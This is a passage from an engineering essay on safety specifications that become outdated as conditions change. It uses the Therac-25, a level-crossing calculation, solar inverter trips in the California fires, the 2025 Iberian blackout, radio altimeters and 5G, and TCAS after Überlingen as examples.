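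Meira-Góes and colleagues applied this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several fatal. In normal use, the operator types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. An X-ray beam is safe only if a component called the flattener is in place. Ordinary model checking shows that both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, are safe if the operator follows this sequence.

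The Therac-20 remains safe if the operator types "e", goes back with the up arrow and changes it to "x". On the Therac-25, an operator who does this can fire the beam before the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 because they were expensive. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed their model of the Therac-25 to ignore keystrokes until the turntable was in position, the model became exactly as tolerant as the Therac-20's.

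The crossing calculation requires only that a train's arrival time, d/v, exceed the sum of the closing and clearing times, b + c. The margin falls to zero at the limit of 44.4 m/s already found if only the train speed changes, and at a clearing time of 1,200/40 − 12 = 18 s if only the clearing time changes.

These two limits cannot both be relied on at once. Suppose the railway raises the top speed to 43 m/s and the highway authority allows longer lorries that need 17 s to clear the crossing.

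| Fastest train | Slowest vehicle | Earliest arrival | Crossing empty from | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 15 s | 30.0 s | 27 s | 3.0 s |
| 43 m/s | 15 s | 27.9 s | 27 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 m/s | 17 s | 30.0 s | 29 s | 1.0 s |
| 43 m/s | 17 s | 27.9 s | 29 s | −1.1 s |

Each authority could check its own change against the original figures and correctly find it safe, but both would be using the same 3 s margin. The clearing time must stay below 1,200/v − 12, so the limit on each quantity depends on the other. The authorities could avoid the problem by dividing the margin in advance. If trains never exceed 42 m/s and the highway authority never admits a vehicle that needs more than 16.5 s to clear, the crossing stays safe, though with less than 0.1 s to spare.

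Extra tolerance can also make it harder to notice that a proof is out of date. With the detector 1,500 m away instead of 1,200 m, the crossing would be safe at train speeds up to about 55.6 m/s. Speeds could then rise much further above the assumed 40 m/s before anyone had a reason to look at the proof, unless a monitor reported how much of the tolerance was in use.

A tolerance also applies only to the requirement it was calculated for. If the regulator requires 10 s of clearance, the highest safe speed falls to 1,200/37, or about 32.4 m/s, and the existing 40 m/s trains are too fast.

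The most serious limit of the method of Meira-Góes and colleagues is that an extra transition can connect only states already in the model, using only actions already in the model. Engineers can also exclude deviations they consider physically impossible, and *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), which uses the same definition of tolerance, still allows this. Excluding these deviations keeps the results relevant, but the judgment that they are impossible is itself an assumption and may become false.

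The inequality for the crossing has the same limitation. No value of v or c can represent the light railcar, and an engineer would have to learn of the new traffic signal before they could allow for the queue.

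## Electricity grids: rules written for machines that are being replaced

A grid code is the technical rules that a power station must meet to connect to an electricity grid. It serves as a specification for the station's controllers, although most codes are written in prose, tables and curves rather than a formal language. Engineers wrote the older codes for large spinning generators. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics instead, and some facts that were true of every spinning generator are not true of them.

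### What the spinning machines provided

Alternating current reverses direction repeatedly, and its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. In a coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric station, a turbine turns a generator's heavy rotor, and the rotor's speed sets the frequency. Engineers call these machines synchronous generators because all their rotors on a grid turn in step. When consumers take more power than the turbines supply, the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. The rotors' inertia, their resistance to changes in speed, makes the frequency change gradually, so a very low frequency is a reliable sign that the grid is badly short of power.

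An inverter turns direct current, such as that from a solar panel, into alternating current. It has no rotor. It measures the voltage wave at its terminals, calculates the frequency, and responds according to its software. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that engineers understand individual inverters well, but not yet the effects of connecting thousands of them to one grid.

Coils and capacitors on an alternating-current grid store energy and return it twice in every cycle. This exchange, measured as reactive power, does no useful work but affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors supply it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

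A transmission line behaves as both a coil and a capacitor. If V is its voltage and I the current through it, the line's net supply of reactive power is roughly

aV² − bI²

where a and b are constants for that line. V stays nearly the same all day, while I depends on how much power the line carries. A heavily loaded line therefore pulls the voltage down, and a lightly loaded one pushes it up.

Grid codes also require plants to keep operating through short disturbances, which is called ride-through. Lightning, fires and fallen trees cause short circuits, and protective equipment disconnects the damaged line within a fraction of a second. The grid still needs its generators running afterwards. A code typically defines how far voltage or frequency can stray, and for how long, before a plant may disconnect.

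### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California, the Blue Cut fire, reached a corridor of high-voltage lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated with the western regional body, WECC. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the fire caused 15 short circuits that day, and solar plants cut their output after four of them. The largest cut, at 11:45, removed 1,178 MW of solar power from the grid, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The plants' inverters stopped because of what they measured, even though the short circuit had not disconnected any of the plants.

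About 700 MW of the loss came about in this way:

1. Two conductors of a 500 kV line short-circuited, and protective equipment disconnected the line within 2.5 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, as it should.
2. The short circuit abruptly shifted and distorted the voltage wave over a wide area.
3. Inverters calculated the frequency from the distorted wave and arrived at a figure below 57 Hz.
4. Their settings required them to shut down within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or less, and they did.
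5. They then waited about five minutes before returning to service.

The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. One cycle at 60 Hz lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so the inverters shut down based on less than one cycle of data. When manufacturers later played recordings of the disturbance into their inverters, one model again calculated a frequency far below the true one and very close to the 57 Hz setting.

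The setting came from a misreading of NERC's standard PRC-024-2. The standard defines a region of frequencies and durations in which a generator must not disconnect. Outside that region, a generator may disconnect to protect itself but does not have to. The rule was "if the frequency is inside the region, stay connected", but manufacturers had also implemented its converse, "if it is outside, disconnect". A table in the standard encouraged this misreading by listing "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below on the western grid. The misreading would do little harm if the frequency were measured correctly, because a grid that has really fallen to 57 Hz is already close to collapse. It became dangerous when a device could calculate 57 Hz on a healthy grid.

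About another 450 MW was lost through momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal. Most of the inverters then in service were set to do this whenever the voltage was more than 10% above or below normal. The affected inverters returned to their earlier output over about two minutes. PRC-024-2 required generators to "remain connected", and some owners and manufacturers took the view that an inverter supplying no current was still connected. A synchronous generator supplies current as long as it is electrically connected, so rules written for such machines had not needed to distinguish between the two. This is the kind of obsolescence in which a term stops referring to what it used to. Roughly 100 MW more shut down to protect themselves from excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

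A standard written for another part of the grid made matters worse. IEEE 1547, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2003, covered generators under 10 MW on local distribution networks. It favoured quick disconnection, and one of the main reasons was to prevent a small generator from supplying power to a street after the utility had cut it off. The electrical code that applied to solar developers required them to buy inverters certified under UL 1741, a test that drew on IEEE 1547. NERC found that, on the transmission grid, developers were consequently installing inverters that conflicted with PRC-024-2.

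PRC-024-2 had been in force for only eleven weeks when the fire broke out, and California already had thousands of megawatts of solar power. Strictly speaking, the standard was wrong for inverters from the start rather than becoming obsolete later. But its vocabulary was outdated, because it came from rotating machines and their protective relays. Revising a rule does not bring it up to date if the new version keeps the old terms and nobody checks what they now refer to.

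Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found more losses of the same type as the one at 11:45, and NERC's list had grown to eleven by May 2017. Most were much smaller than the first. An operator could easily have missed them on an ordinary day, because the monitoring system sampled output only about once every four seconds.

### A second fire

The manufacturer of the affected inverters agreed with the California grid operator to make them wait five seconds before shutting down for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. The change worked on 9 October 2017, when another wildfire, Canyon 2, short-circuited two lines near Los Angeles a little over two minutes apart. No inverter shut down because of a miscalculated frequency.

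The grid still lost 682 MW of solar power after the first short circuit and 937 MW after the second. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) attributes most of the shutdowns to spikes of high voltage lasting less than one cycle. Many inverters compared the unfiltered voltage with the limit in PRC-024-2 and disconnected at once if it was higher. Their owners had made the same mistake as before, this time with the standard's voltage curve, by treating everything outside the "no trip" region as a region where the inverter must trip. NERC and WECC recommended setting the protection to tolerate as much as the equipment could physically withstand.

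Momentary cessation also recurred, and two controllers prolonged it even though each was working as intended. When the voltage recovered, the inverters began restoring their output and then returned control to the plant's central controller, which limited how quickly output could rise. In normal operation that limit helps operators balance supply and demand, but here it delayed power that the grid needed immediately. Some inverters also detected current flowing backwards on their direct-current side and classed it as a major fault that required a manual reset. Those inverters stayed off for 81 minutes on average.

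NERC's advice changed between the two investigations. In June 2017 it asked that inverters restore their output within five seconds. In February 2018, NERC and WECC recommended that new plants not use momentary cessation, and that existing plants unable to avoid it recover within half a second. Simulations after the first fire had shown that one transmission fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to voltages low enough to trigger momentary cessation.

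The frequency repair therefore fixed the problem it targeted but left the standard's voltage rules open to the same misreading. A search for every other place where manufacturers had read "may trip" as "must trip" might have revealed this in advance. The short spikes and the conflict between controllers would have been harder to find that way, because they came from equipment that PRC-024-2 hardly described.

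### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by two engineers from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout caused by excessively high voltage.

Spain's Operating Procedure 7.4, in force since 2000, required synchronous generators to control voltage by adjusting how much reactive power they absorbed or supplied. A 2014 royal decree required renewable plants only to keep a fixed power factor, meaning a fixed ratio of reactive power to useful power. At the decree's extreme value of 0.98, a plant producing 100 MW would absorb about 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power, and only 10 Mvar if its output fell by half, whatever the voltage.

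This arrangement works if enough synchronous generators are running near where the voltage needs control. This became harder to ensure as renewable plants replaced them. On the day of the blackout, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west. According to Bialek, only ten conventional stations were providing voltage support, and few of them were in the south-west.

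In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Investigators traced the first oscillation to the controls of inverter-based plant in southern Spain. The second was a familiar type, in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and switching lines back in, which also left the lines more lightly loaded. If a current I that flowed through one line divides equally between two identical lines, the reactive power they supply doubles, from aV² to 2aV², while the amount they absorb halves, from bI² to 2b(I/2)² = bI²/2. The operators' measures therefore raised the voltage, though it was still within its limits at 12:32.

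| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plant disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar plant disconnected across several provinces |
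| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected |

At each stage the grid lost plants that had been absorbing reactive power, and the remaining lines carried less current. Both effects raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect. The fixed power factor had already contributed before the first large disconnection. If all the plants behind the initial 500 MW reduction had been absorbing at a power factor of 0.98, the reduction alone would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption while the voltage was rising. Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but operators had switched some off during the oscillations and did not have time to reconnect them, which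 had to be done by hand.

Spain's voltage rules also left little margin. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report, explains that the usual European range for a 400 kV grid is 380 to 420 kV, while Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV in transient conditions. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, so the margin between the highest permitted voltage and a permitted disconnection was 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. Where the margin was zero, a cascade could begin at 435 kV with both the grid and the generators within their limits.

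The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects some consumers when the frequency falls. This helps when a grid has lost too much generation, because cutting demand restores the balance. In Spain and Portugal it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting consumers raised the voltage, because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either. According to simulations by ENTSO-E's panel, more inertia would not have helped. The panel recommended new defence plans that also respond to fast changes in voltage.

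### Was the rule outdated, or did people fail to follow it?

The parties have disagreed over this since the summer of 2025, with a lot of money and legal liability at stake. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, says in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that generators broke the rules. It concludes that plants subject to Procedure 7.4 did not absorb the reactive power they should have, and that others disconnected while the voltage was still within the range they had to tolerate. The company had planned the day "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. This was an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, like the assumption that train drivers keep to the speed limit.

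The regulator, the National Markets and Competition Commission (CNMC), also stressed in June that synchronous plants had already had voltage-control obligations since 2000, and wind and solar plants since 2014 (CNMC, 2025). But its press release describes the wind and solar obligation as keeping reactive power within certain limits, which is much less than controlling voltage.

Generating companies have an interest in the opposite answer. Two of the largest, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit. EPRI describes voltage control in Spain as a long-standing, systemic problem, with voltages repeatedly above their limits and equipment often disconnecting as a result. It adds that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for 28 April than for any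 earlier day of 2025. EPRI also notes that a rapid change on the 400 kV grid could push voltages too high on the 220 kV side of the substations through which many renewable plants connect. The voltage at a plant might therefore have been too high while the transmission grid was within its limits, although this does not excuse the plants whose protection settings were too low.

The expert panel's findings support parts of both cases. Many protection settings departed from the requirements, and some conventional generators did not meet a rule that their reactive power match its reference value at least 75% of the time. But the panel found that the requirements did not specify how, or how quickly, a generator should respond to changing voltage, and that missing the 75% mark had no economic consequence. Red Eléctrica says Procedure 7.4 requires dynamic control, but if the panel is right, much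 of that requirement was in the operator's understanding of the procedure rather than in its text.

Better compliance might well have prevented the blackout, since the panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. But the fixed-power-factor rule was itself flawed, because a renewable plant that obeyed it perfectly still absorbed less reactive power when its output fell, whatever the voltage. Stricter enforcement of that rule would only have produced more of this behaviour. Red Eléctrica concedes this in its own first recommendation, which is that all generation should provide dynamic voltage control. Bialek, who is outside the dispute, similarly argues that Spain expanded renewables without adapting how it ran the grid, and observes that Portugal and Great Britain already used renewable plants to control voltage.

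Spanish officials knew that some of their rules no longer suited the grid. The clearest example is the network tariff for consumers. CNMC's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2025* (2025) explains that the tariff penalised consumers for absorbing too much reactive power but not for supplying it, because excess absorption was the problem when it was designed. By the 2020s, lightly loaded lines were supplying too much reactive power, especially at night, and the grid needed consumers to absorb more, which the tariff discouraged.

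Red Eléctrica first proposed a new voltage-control service in June 2021. CNMC raised concerns about its design and ran two trials. In the first, from February to July 2023, renewable plants in Galicia and Andalusia showed that they could adjust their reactive power in response to real-time instructions. CNMC received a revised proposal in March 2024 and opened a consultation that November. The revision of Procedure 7.4 passed on 12 June 2025, six and a half weeks after the blackout. This mismatch was known but took four years to correct, whereas the false frequency readings in California came to light only through a large loss.

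The revised procedure kept a basic service much like the old one and added a voluntary, paid service in which plants follow the operator's instructions for voltage or reactive power in real time. Plants took time to join. In October 2025, after further sharp swings in voltage, Red Eléctrica asked for urgent changes to other procedures (CNMC, 2025), and the regulator approved temporary measures within two weeks. By 22 June 2026, 22 GW of plant out of a potential 63 GW had qualified for the real-time service under Procedure 7.4, and only 8 GW of that was renewable, cogeneration or waste plant (CNMC, *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026*, 2026).

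Many of the others could hold a fixed target for voltage or reactive power but lacked the communication equipment to receive changing ones. CNMC therefore created an intermediate service for them, in which the operator can send a new target by email with at least four hours' notice. It also raised the basic payment for the real-time service from €1 to €2 per megavar-hour, and set a higher payment for when a plant has no sun or wind, because its inverters must then draw power from the grid to provide the service. CNMC plans a third round of changes. It is still unclear whether the companies broke the old rules. CNMC began proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several generating companies in April 2026, and Bialek, writing in August, knew of no results.

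### Equipment already in the ground

A new grid code can easily require more of plants that have yet to be built. Applying it to existing plants is harder, because their owners bought equipment that met the rules at the time. Regulators can either exempt those plants, which leaves the old assumption false for as long as they run, or make somebody pay to retrofit them.

NERC's investigation of the Blue Cut fire shows why regulators might want to exempt older inverters. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or possibly replacement before they could keep supplying current at low voltage. Other manufacturers had gone out of business, and test laboratories that had certified five-year-old models no longer existed. In some plants, a replacement inverter would need a different direct-current voltage, so the owner would have to rewire the panels.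 NERC later wrote a separate ride-through standard for inverters, PRC-029-1, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in July 2025. The standard allows exemptions for older plants with documented hardware limits.

As exemptions accumulate, plants on the same grid come to follow different rules. Spain's disconnection thresholds of 435 and 440 kV came from plants of different ages, and a plant's duty to provide reactive power also depends on its technology and connection date. To predict how the grid will respond, an engineer needs the rules for every generation of plant still running. The share of plants under each set of rules changes whenever an owner replaces equipment.

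Germany chose to retrofit its existing solar inverters. Its rules for low-voltage networks had required them to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, which was a harmless way to remove surplus power when there were few of them. By about 2011 the country had many gigawatts of rooftop solar with the same threshold. If the frequency had reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, the grid could have lost far more than the 3,000 MW that the continental reserves were meant to replace after a sudden loss. The rule had become dangerous because so many inverters would disconnect at once, although no single inverter had changed. The System Stability Ordinance of 2012 required local network operators to have the settings changed on roughly 300,000 installations so that they would no longer all disconnect at the same frequency.

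Britain had a related problem with loss-of-mains protection, which disconnects a small generator if the surrounding network becomes isolated from the main grid. Many of the relays inferred isolation from a frequency that changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. This was a good test while the main grid itself never moved that fast, but its speed depends on how much energy its rotors store. If the rotors hold energy E and the grid suddenly loses generation P, the rotors make up the difference by slowing down. Their energy is proportional to the square of the frequency f, so initially

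rate of fall = f × P / 2E

On a 50 Hz grid with 200 gigajoules of stored energy, losing 1 GW of generation makes the frequency fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 200), or exactly 0.125 Hz per second. The stored energy fell as synchronous stations closed. With 100 gigajoules, the same loss gives 0.25 Hz per second, and relays with the old setting would disconnect healthy generators just when the grid was short of power. Between 2019 and 2022, the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme paid generator owners to raise the threshold to 1 Hz per second or fit new relays.

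Both retrofits mostly involved settings or small pieces of equipment, and for both someone could calculate the relevant number in advance. Inverters whose hardware cannot supply current at low voltage would cost more to fix. Exempting them may be reasonable while they are few, but the German case shows that an exemption can become intolerable simply because the exempt capacity grows. A regulator who grants one therefore also needs to set the total capacity at which it will end.

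### Comparing the model with the grid

Before a plant connects to the grid, engineers simulate its behavior in a disturbance. After the Canyon 2 fire, NERC and WECC found that the generic models in common use did not reproduce all aspects of how real inverters behaved. A plant could have passed a study based on such a model and still disconnected in the next fire. The study would not reveal the error because it assumes the model is correct, just as the proof of a level crossing assumes the speed limit is correct.

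MOD-033-3, a North American (NERC) standard approved in February 2026, keeps an existing requirement that planners compare their models with the grid's measured behaviour at least every 24 months. One comparison covers steady operation, such as the power flowing through each line, and another uses the grid's recorded response to an actual disturbance. A companion standard, MOD-026-2, covers models of individual plants, including inverter-based ones. These standards make validation a recurring task with a deadline, which a controller that stays in one place would otherwise lack.

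Such a check needs suitable data as well as a date. The dynamic comparison has to wait for a suitable disturbance, because steady operation reveals little about ride-through and a planner cannot short-circuit a 500 kV line just to obtain data. The recording must also be fine enough to show the disturbance. In California, samples taken every four seconds could show that output had fallen, but not always whether an inverter had shut down or only paused. Two years is also a long time on a grid that is adding thousands of megawatts of new equipment a year.

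Some of the new equipment consumes power rather than generating it. Planners have long treated demand as changing gradually, since millions of customers rarely act together. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW quickly switched to their own backup power. Their protection systems counted the dips and transferred the load after a set number, which is a reasonable way to protect computers. This left the grid with far too much generation, so frequency and voltage rose and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

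Ride-through used to be a duty only for generators, because only they were thought large enough to matter. Authorities are now writing similar duties for data centres and must again decide how to treat existing equipment. This time, the customers bought their backup systems so that they could disconnect from the grid at the first sign of trouble.

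## Aviation: certified equipment in an airspace that keeps changing

An airliner can fly for thirty years under an approval that a regulator granted before the design entered passenger service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the airworthiness rules. The certificate covers every aircraft built to that design. As with California's older inverters, later rules affect those aircraft only if somebody makes their owners comply.

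### How a certified requirement changes

For equipment such as an altimeter, an industry committee usually starts by writing a minimum performance standard. The FAA cites that standard in a technical standard order, and a manufacturer that meets the order can sell the same unit for many types of aircraft. The company that holds the aircraft's type certificate decides what else the installed unit must do.

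Software has its own standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers must trace every requirement through to code and tests, and the demands are strictest where a failure could cause a crash. When they modify approved software, they carry out a change impact analysis to work out which requirements, code, timing margins and tests the modification affects, and repeat any verification it may have undermined. They also have to reconsider the software if it moves to another aircraft, a check that might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. But a change in the airspace alone doesn't trigger this analysis, because neither the software nor the aircraft has been modified.

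In that case the FAA has to act. Its quickest tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A directive can require a repair, or forbid certain operations until the owner makes one. Revising an equipment standard takes longer, and the revised standard normally applies only to newly approved equipment unless the FAA also writes an operating rule that sets a deadline for existing aircraft to comply.

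### Radio altimeters and 5G

A radio altimeter calculates an aircraft's height above the ground from the faint echo of a radio signal. Automatic landing systems use the reading to determine when to raise the nose and reduce power, as do the systems that warn of terrain, wind shear and other aircraft to determine when to issue a warning. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

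Radio altimeters worldwide use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. According to the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), the neighbouring bands carried only satellite and other low-powered signals before 2020, and these caused no interference. The American industry standard for altimeters, DO-155, dates from 1974, long before anyone planned mobile networks in those bands. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages most civilian use of the radio spectrum, opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to high-powered mobile services. An altimeter that had worked for twenty years might now lose the echo or calculate a wrong height. This is obsolescence in the strict sense, because the altimeters had not changed and the neighbouring bands really did carry only low-powered signals when engineers certified the equipment.

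The FCC made its decision in public, and RTCA published a study of the likely interference that October, so the obsolescence was not silent. But the FAA regulates aircraft and has no authority over transmitters, so it could respond only by restricting the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) gives the history of the main directives for airliners, and *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (Walsh, 2026) reports the latest proposal.

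| Date | Directive | Effect on aircraft whose altimeters cannot tolerate 5G |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2021-23-12 | No automatic or low-visibility landings that need the altimeter, wherever official notices identify 5G interference |
| May 2023 | 2023-10-02 | The same limits across the contiguous United States after June 2023, and a compulsory upgrade for US airlines by February 2024 |
| June 2026 | 2026-13-02 | Similar limits and a similar upgrade rule for flights in Canadian airspace |
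| October 2026 | Proposed | Limits on certain helicopter approaches, autopilot modes, take-offs and landings in Canada |

The upgrade for airlines addressed a slower danger than a bad landing. Repeated false warnings could teach crews to ignore real ones.

Canada's spectrum regulator had restricted transmitters around the busiest airports from July 2023, which kept the old assumption closer to the truth. In late March 2026 Transport Canada told the FAA that these exclusion zones would end on 1 July, and that the remaining measures would protect only aircraft with tolerant altimeters. The FAA published its directive on 30 June, and it took effect the next day. The agency estimated that about 1,000 American aircraft were affected, but had no definitive count of how many had upgraded since July 2023.

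Nobody has traced a crash to 5G, but this is poor evidence about what would happen at full power, because the record comes from years when mobile companies voluntarily limited their signals and airlines avoided the riskiest landings. One public commenter on the FAA's 2026 rule doubted that it was needed, and CTIA, the American wireless industry's association, cited studies in which existing filters worked better than expected.

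A false altimeter reading can come from faulty equipment as well as from a change in the surroundings. In November 2026 the FAA ordered new altimeter cables for certain Boeing 787s after reports of unreliable readings during landing, according to EconoTimes' *FAA requires cable replacements on certain Boeing 787 aircraft*. Replacing the faulty cables restores the conditions the specification assumed.

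### A second upgrade

In July 2025, Congress ordered the FCC to auction more spectrum, this time closer to the frequencies that altimeters use. Mobile services may start using 3.98 to 4.14 GHz on 31 December 2030. The FAA responded with a rule that sets how much interference every altimeter in the contiguous United States must tolerate. Boeing and Honeywell agreed that no existing altimeter could meet this requirement, so airlines that have already upgraded once must upgrade again. Large airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, and all other aircraft with altimeters by 31 October 2034. The FAA estimates the total cost at $4.8 to $7.1 billion, most of which the auction winners will pay.

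The FAA and FCC wrote their new rules together, and a short calculation connects them. The FCC's power limit is equivalent to about 1,600 watts per megahertz in each polarisation. At 35 feet (10.67 m), that power is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π × 10.67² ≈ 1,430 m², so an aircraft there receives about 1.1 watts per square metre. The FAA multiplies this by four as a safety margin, which gives 4.4 watts per square metre. At the nearest mobile frequency, an altimeter must tolerate 8.9 watts per square metre.

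There is less room for stray emissions inside the altimeters' own band, which no filter can remove. The FAA also multiplies the level of these emissions by about three, in case several base stations transmit at once. The result equals the level an altimeter must tolerate, leaving no room beyond the safety margin. The FCC had to tighten its limit on these emissions from the older mobile band as well.

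CTIA objected to the 35-foot distance and proposed 300 feet horizontally, where the signal would be about 73 times weaker. The FAA replied that safe locations could not offset a dangerous one, and that some heliports allow an antenna 45 feet from their centre. It chose 35 feet because a small airliner's wing would hit the mast at any shorter distance.

The pilots' union ALPA worried that people outside aviation would treat the altimeters' tolerance as a limit for their own emissions and use up the safety margin. The highway authority and the railway could do the same with the crossing's 3 s. The FAA kept the margin in its analysis, but only the FCC can stop a future transmitter from using it. Altimeters must also tolerate some interference from frequencies above their band, where mobile services may come next, but the FAA says it cannot guarantee that this tolerance will be enough.

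RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are still writing the new industry standard together, as DO-155A and ED-30A. EUROCAE's *Advancing Industry Standards* reports that they abandoned an interim guidance document to focus on the full standard, and that a final consultation was due by September 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-119*, the working group's page, still listed a draft that month and gave a target publication date of 31 March 2027. The FCC's auction begins four weeks later, on 27 April, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*.

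Europe's aviation regulator asked the FAA to wait until engineers had validated the standard, and warned that altimeters built only to the American rule might need replacing again. The FAA refused because waiting would leave airlines too little time to install the altimeters. It published the rule on 31 July 2026 and plans new technical standard orders for altimeters and their antennas once the standard is ready. The FAA had already reduced the required tolerance in one narrow range of frequencies to a quarter of its original value, because Honeywell found in testing that the original requirement was too hard to meet.

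### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence when pilots and controllers have let two aircraft come too close. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates the time until each reaches its closest point. If that time is too short, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

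On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

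TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would obey it. The version then in use, 7.0, could reverse its advice if one aircraft did the opposite of what it was told, but this sometimes failed when the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as can happen when both are descending. European engineers monitoring TCAS in service had identified this weakness before the collision. They also found that some pilots misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, when it always meant to do so more slowly.

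Version 7.1 of TCAS detects when two aircraft are still converging despite its advice and reverses that advice sooner. It also replaces the misunderstood instruction with "level off, level off". RTCA published the standard for version 7.1 in 2008, and the European Union required it on existing airliners from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Regulators also made it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

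Both flaws came from assumptions that had been wrong from the start, since there is no sign that pilots used to obey the system more reliably or understand the instruction better. Monitoring in service revealed these errors. It could also have caught an assumption that became false later, because the engineers were comparing what pilots did with what the design relied on them to do.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

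The FAA developed a successor, ACAS X, partly because it expected air traffic to change. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, whereas a computer calculates those of ACAS X from a model of how aircraft encounters unfold. The model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and every piece of advice. A state s includes the aircraft's positions and speeds and the previous advice. The computer scores each advisory a by

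Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, b)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the advisories b available there. R is a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. P is the model's probability of moving from s to s′. The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter and stores the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores nearest to the current state, interpolates between them, applies some further rules and gives the best advice.

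P is thus a numerical model of the environment. If pilots start reacting more slowly or other aircraft start manoeuvring more sharply, the table still holds the best advice for the old probabilities. Engineers can recalculate the table from a new model, which is easier than rewriting hundreds of rules, but they first have to discover that the old model is wrong.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table against a separate proof. They defined a near collision as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. For each type of advice they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision. They proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion.

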